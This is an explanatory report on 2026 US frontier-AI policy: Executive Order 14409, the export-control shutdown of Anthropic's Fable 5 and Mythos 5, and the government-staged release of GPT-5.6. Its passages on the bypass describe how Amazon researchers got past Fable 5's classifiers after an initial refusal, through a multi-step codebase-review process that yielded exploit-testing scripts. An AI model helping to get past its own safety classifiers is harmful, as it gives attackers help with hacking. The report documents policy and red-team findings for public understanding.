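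The main commercial objection was the length of the review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, a 90-day wait could last until a model was no longer new. Several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models that early. Industry officials asked for 14 days, according to the Politico report *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). But not every company opposed the plan. OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured voluntary testing.

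On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

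It is less certain why Trump changed his mind, because most accounts come from anonymous sources. Politico's sources said David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, played the central role. After Sacks took part in a review of the order that week, White House officials thought he supported it. On Wednesday night he began to raise concerns, including that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", a senior White House official told Cai and colleagues. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews would slow them down in the race with China. He did not respond to Politico's request for comment, but later wrote publicly that Trump understood unnecessary regulation to be the biggest threat to American innovation.

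The role of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is disputed. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and the Washington Post said that their calls, along with Sacks's, persuaded him not to sign. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), Musk called this false, writing that he did not know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump after the decision. Semafor described less direct lobbying, in which industry figures appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and to Vance's staff.

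Sacks may not have needed to push very hard. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was wanted only by "doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Four people also told Politico that the postponement was partly because several chief executives could not come at such short notice and their companies were sending less senior people.

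### How the order came back

After the cancellation, Wiles took charge of a group of officials, and she, Bessent and Cairncross worked to revive the order. The aides argued that the administration could not put off a framework for the technology indefinitely, according to two officials in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies supported them, warning that their models would only become more powerful. Bessent also wanted a decision because he hoped to explore a similar arrangement with China, and those talks had to wait until the administration settled its domestic policy.

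Some of Trump's supporters wanted a stricter order than the one he had turned down. More than 60 loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before their release. The day after the cancelled ceremony, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll of Republican voters. It found that 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block those that threatened national security. WIRED's sources did not mention the letter or the poll as a reason for Trump's decision. They said he was satisfied once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

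Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump gave his approval that night. Aides drafted the final wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order that day without a ceremony.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the order's text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences: the order shortened the window from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

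Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* gives Sacks more credit than this comparison supports. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window and a voluntary framework, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for language ruling out mandatory licensing. But the framework was already voluntary in May, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, noted that the May draft also ruled out licensing. Sacks may have won those points during the earlier drafting, but they do not explain why Trump signed the order in June after refusing to in May. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war". That slightly understates the importance of the shorter window, which was the change companies had most wanted, though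 they had asked for 14 days.

### What the order does

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the government's own defences. Within 30 days, the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national-security systems had to prioritise protecting their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies. It also had to help states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate.

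The government was short of skilled people for these tasks. The order gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand cybersecurity hiring through a programme called the US Tech Force. That programme had begun in December and brought in ten employees by June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that the administration's own staff cuts had gutted the government's security teams.

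The Treasury had 30 days to set up a vulnerability clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and distribute the repairs. A model that finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks makes this work much more urgent, because people still have to sort and fix them. CISA would normally do this work. A technology industry source told Axios in May that it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos might explain the choice of the Treasury.

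A **covered frontier model** is one that falls under the order because of its advanced cyber capability. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring such capabilities and setting the threshold, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. The order itself gives no numerical threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but do not have to.

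**Early access.** Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules protecting confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government would also jointly choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

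In the official text, this period comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although many reports described it as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access lasts, or set a time for public release. A participating company could therefore end up waiting well over 30 days to release a model to the public.

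Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot cite that section as authority for a licence. Departments keep the powers they already have under other laws, which the order's general provisions expressly preserve. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that the government left out of the trusted partners could not sue under it.

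The order requires the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. This explicitly includes using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The order relies on existing laws against computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new offence.

### How it differs from Biden's order

Biden's 2023 order applied to models trained with more than a published amount of computing power, which a company could calculate before training began. Trump's order covers models based on what they can do, which is a better guide to danger because a small model may be better at hacking than a large one. But because the threshold is classified, the public cannot check how the government applies it, and a developer may not know what the threshold is until it asks.

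Trump's order also covers fewer dangers, because the 2026 framework is limited to cyber capabilities. Biden's order had included biological weapons and the evasion of human control, and Trump's own Action Plan had named several kinds of weapon. Mythos had given officials a concrete example of the cyber danger, but they had no equivalent for the others.

Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their training plans and test results. Trump's order cites no statute as authority for its framework and requires nothing of developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents this as a choice, contrasting Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working "hand-in-hand with American industry". But according to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without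 a statute to support it.

Yet the new framework invites companies to hand over more than Biden required. Companies had to give Biden's officials information, whereas Trump's officials hope to get the model itself before release and to help choose its first outside users. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

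### Too weak, too strong or about right

Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reported. He has a strong case on the text alone. A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty, and one that takes part can release a model whatever the government finds. The order also does nothing about dangers other than cyberattacks. But Sanders gives little weight to informal pressure. Any company with federal customers had seen from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic what might happen if it refused.

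Free-market critics worried about this kind of pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and said it was not really voluntary. He feared that officials would use such open-ended arrangements to influence other things, including what models may output. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute was more favourable, calling the order "a step in the right direction". But he said the NSA director's discretion was a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

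The Glasswing episode supports their view that a voluntary arrangement can amount to control, because the White House had stopped Anthropic from adding companies even though it had no formal power to license models. It also weakens the case for no order, since officials were already intervening without one. On the day of the signing, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations.

The White House said it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would harm free speech and innovation. It also said that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", although the framework gives the government a say in which companies get the most powerful models first. Just Security objected that the leading companies would share this power by helping to design the framework and choose the trusted partners, while smaller competitors had no guaranteed part in either.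 This may help explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, but companies that expect the government to intervene anyway also have good reason to prefer a known procedure.

The lobbying firm BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, focused more on the change in attitude, which he told NOTUS was an "immense shift" for a White House that had previously rejected AI safety as a concern (*Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*).

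Frazier and Rozenshtein made the most careful defence of the order a week before it was signed, when it appeared to have been abandoned. They accepted that companies taking part in a review would release their models later than those that did not, that officials could use the review to favour some firms, and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory. But they thought the danger of cyberattacks outweighed these drawbacks, and that without an agreed procedure the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms it set case by case. They warned that in a crisis the White House would then improvise and probably overreach.

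This is a good argument for having a procedure, but the order only told agencies to design one, and much of it was to be secret. Ten days after Trump signed the order, before agencies had written the procedure, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers against two Anthropic models.

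## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Two months earlier, it had judged Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, too dangerous to release. That Friday, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive, which barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

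### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block answers to requests that look like hacking. Anthropic knew that classifiers miss some hacking requests, so it set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra refusals a "safety margin".

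The security agencies already distrusted Anthropic by the time Fable 5 appeared. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises a Washington Post account that Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, which the administration approved, and then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, published by Tom's Hardware and citing WIRED, identifies the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when officials asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. As Gizmodo pointed out, the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, whose researchers supplied the immediate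 trigger for the order.

Those researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found a way round its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback, which would mean that officials were already looking for problems. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, so it stood to lose from a crackdown.

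Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Wiles met Bessent, Cairncross and others on Friday morning. One official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat".

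Amodei joined three calls that day with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not remove the safeguards in general. Bessent and Cairncross did not accept this. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

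The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models. According to fuller accounts, this request came on the Friday, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, though the official's wording suggests it came before the launch. Anthropic says it had told the government about the launch several times and had received explicit approval.

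### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The directive applied to anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they lived. It therefore covered some of Anthropic's staff. Its terms would have let most Americans keep using Fable 5.

The order took effect immediately, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Even a check at login would have missed many people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies had built the models into internal tools and automated systems, which could let foreign employees use Fable 5 without signing in to Anthropic.

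Officials knew the order would take the models offline, and wanted it to. Soon after the shutdown, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had used export controls to cut off everyone, Americans included. Three weeks later, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) supplied good evidence for this. A US official said that Amodei called Lutnick back on Friday night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. The official also said Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction.

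### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through regulations covering physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Until June the department had applied these rules to AI almost entirely by controlling chips. A Biden-era rule would also have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

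Under these rules, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export." The rule exists because an engineer who learns how to make something can take the knowledge home.

The bureau normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before imposing a control, but it can also impose one immediately by sending a single company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for certain transactions. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence for any transfer of the two models to a foreign person until the bureau changed or withdrew the requirement, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

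One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited, according to Mayer Brown's summary for clients (2026), was the department's statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same section of the act requires consultation between agencies and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had skipped both steps in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026).

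The other was a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this choice odd, because the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national. The department can partly answer this objection, because the regulation also covers diversion, in which a buyer in a friendly country passes the item on. Officials suspected something like this in the Korean case, but Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence use he feared.

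Even if both grounds are sound, the department has to show that someone who uses a hosted model receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the government might be controlling. The weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Individual answers might also qualify, because instructions for a cyberattack could count as information needed to use hacking tools that the regulations already control. But that would justify controlling only some answers, and Lutnick's letter named the models.

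Simply using the model is the hardest case for the department. A customer sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights or code. The bureau said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law went that far.

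The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If access lets a competitor copy the model's abilities, then access gives away technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the mere possibility of extraction has not been enough to trigger the rule before.

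Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, though he wrote a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Loveless made the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This argument is convincing for a model's weights, but it doesn't settle whether a customer who types a question has received them. Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

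### What the bypass showed

Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, instead described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

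Anthropic said in its longer account on 30 June, but not in its first, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This makes the officials' alarm easier to understand, but Anthropic said all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

These tests are good evidence that Fable 5's output was nothing special, but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and Fable 5 had Mythos-level skills behind its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the researchers had only got into the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless. The serious danger would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of attacks. Nobody had found one in thousands of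 hours of testing by Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. But Anthropic admitted that someone probably would eventually, and most of that testing took place before the public had access.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave her a copy. She told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that the researchers had asked three Claude models to examine open-source code with known vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers then used a manual process of several steps to get scripts that tested whether a repair worked. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, because people who fix software need to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. An attacker can use much the same information, so part of the dispute was over how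 much help to deny defenders to hinder attackers.

More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They said Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models had been doing it since the previous year. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 does so more effectively than any other model. Officials who believed that claim had some reason to treat a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards differently from one in a competitor's.

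Outsiders could check very little of this. The government did not publish its order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, but Lutnick had not given specific details of the concern even to Anthropic. The NSA's review and the government's own tests remained secret. Moussouris could judge the Amazon report, but Anthropic had chosen her to see it. The four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and asked whether the department had held every model to the same standard.

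### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks stalled on Tuesday, with officials reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many outside experts think no current model can meet that standard. Sacks had meanwhile said the problem "should be easily resolved".

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became more involved as the talks became more technical, and went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the company arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told it that its changes were not good enough.

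On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

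The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment does not contradict the official's account, because strong safeguards can still have one flaw that needs fixing. But it is hard to reconcile with an emergency that justified withdrawing the whole model.

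Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It would give the government earlier access to models that advance security-related capabilities, and to their safeguards.
- It would report significant jailbreaks quickly and share its intelligence about attackers before publication.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary industry standard.

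Anthropic said that these reflected existing work as well as new proposals. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Given Anthropic's tests, Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure.

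Lutnick kept the option of reimposing controls. In a 26 June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change". Noqta, a small technology site, reports that the 30 June letter contained a similar warning and added that controls could return if Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, said that the immediate crisis had passed but that the terms deserved careful scrutiny.

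### Emergency, retaliation or improvisation

Officials probably did believe they faced a security emergency. They had worried about Mythos since April, and a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success was telling them that Anthropic's safeguards had failed. Bessent and Wiles, who attended the Friday meeting, had led the effort to repair relations with Anthropic, so they had no obvious wish to start another fight. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

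This explains the government's urgency much better than its choice of target. The government had helped test the safeguards before the launch and, according to Anthropic, had approved the launch. The weaker models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale. An administration official responded that no other model had reached Mythos's level, but that level was already known when Fable 5 was launched. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders officials had wanted to help.

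Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. They cited the jailbreak publicly. Albergotti's source pointed to China, but Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access during the talks about Fable 5. Another official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. That would have been a reason to delay the launch even if no one had found a jailbreak.

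Suspicion of retaliation was reasonable after the contract dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the controls and said that events had proved him right to expel Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, who supports tighter oversight of AI, noted the administration's open hostility to the company and asked whether "something else" was behind the decision. Officials spoke about Anthropic in personal terms. "They screwed us," one said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might solve the problem if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible.

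But the rest of the record doesn't fit well with a plan to punish Anthropic. Officials asked the company to act voluntarily before they imposed the controls, then lifted them within three weeks, and Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Officials also asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That request shows they were willing to restrict a company they liked, although it came two weeks after the directive and so can't prove that they would have treated both companies alike on 12 June.

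A milder version of the charge is more convincing, that mistrust of Anthropic affected the decision even though nobody set out to punish the company. After the surprise over the Glasswing list, officials seem to have thought Amodei's technical objections were evasive. One source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously instead of dismissing it.

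The order's form is best explained as improvisation. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that agencies had almost certainly not finished the classified testing process that Trump had ordered only ten days earlier. So officials had no agreed threshold, no standard for a serious jailbreak and no power written for the purpose. They instead used a regulation about foreign military intelligence and worked out the conditions for lifting the ban afterwards. Sources told Axios that this approach was too blunt for a situation that needed precision.

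The order was not entirely improvised, however. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over the Korean company, and the NSA was reportedly already lobbying for them. Officials had therefore settled on export controls before Amazon gave them a reason to use them on Fable 5. The lack of a procedure also does not explain why they couldn't wait a few more days for technical talks, as they did once the models were offline. Most likely, their fear was real, they had a legal power ready to use, and they didn't trust Anthropic enough to wait through the weekend.

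### Customers, allies and Anthropic's own proposal

Customers lost a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check which of their systems sent requests to Fable 5 and to review the nationality of the people using those systems, even if they switched to another model. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals do not care about export rules. He thought the government should focus on strengthening defences.

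The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". At the G7 summit in France the following week, allied governments called for cooperation on safety standards. Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the controls conflicted with the administration's own programme for exporting American AI to allies. Foreign governments considering such a purchase now had to consider that Washington could switch the model off with a single letter.

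Days before the directive, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block or deter deployment of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it supported a statutory power to block unsafe deployments, through a process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

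Sacks thought it was hypocritical that Anthropic, which had always put safety first, now, he wrote, "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He had a point, because a developer will often think a finding against its model is wrong, and a power to block models would be useless if the developer could veto it. But the process Amodei proposed would have let Anthropic see the evidence and contest it in front of someone other than the officials who had already made up their minds.

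## GPT-5.6 and the unpublished testing framework

In late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of customers and released the model to everyone two weeks later. Officials then completed the testing framework, under which companies give the government early access to models, and decided not to publish it. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the government was licensing AI models without a law authorizing it.

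### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The request came from the White House offices of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. They wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved partners, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

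The source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support the comparison. Its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), reported that Sol, the most powerful of three versions, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at attacking software, while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety policy, though it conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

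The request is easier to defend than the shutdown of Fable 5, because officials acted before customers depended on the model. It also weakened the suspicion that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that people had wondered since 12 June whether Anthropic was a special case or the first example of an industry-wide policy, and that the news about OpenAI answered the question.

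OpenAI opened its limited preview on 26 June to around 20 companies. It wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and knew that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer.

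OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It agreed because it thought this was the best way to get a broad release within weeks. According to the Center for American Progress, Altman began his own post with "Bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

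Others worried about the effect on competition. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) that AI had progressed quickly partly because laboratories kept overtaking one another. A review that delays whichever company is ahead would weaken that competition. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market."

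The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI made the model generally available the next day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leaders (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). But a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the talks and that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". He did not describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests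 found a serious weakness, which would be the best argument for testing.

### Who gets a model first

Officials soon appeared to be choosing the first users of other models too. On 17 July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Its two anonymous sources said the companies had previously made that choice themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

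The change was probably less abrupt than CNBC's sources suggested, because in the spring the White House had already stopped Anthropic from adding companies to Glasswing. The official's denial also doesn't quite rebut the report, because a government can leave the release date to the company and still decide who gets the model before that date.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, connected the new controls to Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had announced three days earlier. Gold Eagle is the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order told the Treasury to set up. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency CISA run it with companies that volunteer, using frontier models to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reported that the White House said the clearinghouse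 was already receiving vulnerability reports and deciding which flaws to patch first.

A programme like this gives officials a reason to care who has the models, since a utility or a bank would struggle to search its own systems for flaws without one. But under Trump's order, the developer and the government choose the early users together. If CNBC's sources are right, officials have taken more control than the order gave them.

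De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had access by early August, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. An organisation on the list can repair its software and build products before its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagined a worse use of the power to choose who gets access, in which officials secretly gave the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and kept it from the Democrats. Nobody has produced evidence of anything similar, but a secret list would make such evidence hard to find.

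### What is known about the framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about the next steps were under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though the official said the government was engaging with "many more" companies. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported confirmation that the framework was complete, but gave no details of its contents. On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) had named Cairncross's office as the host of the meeting.

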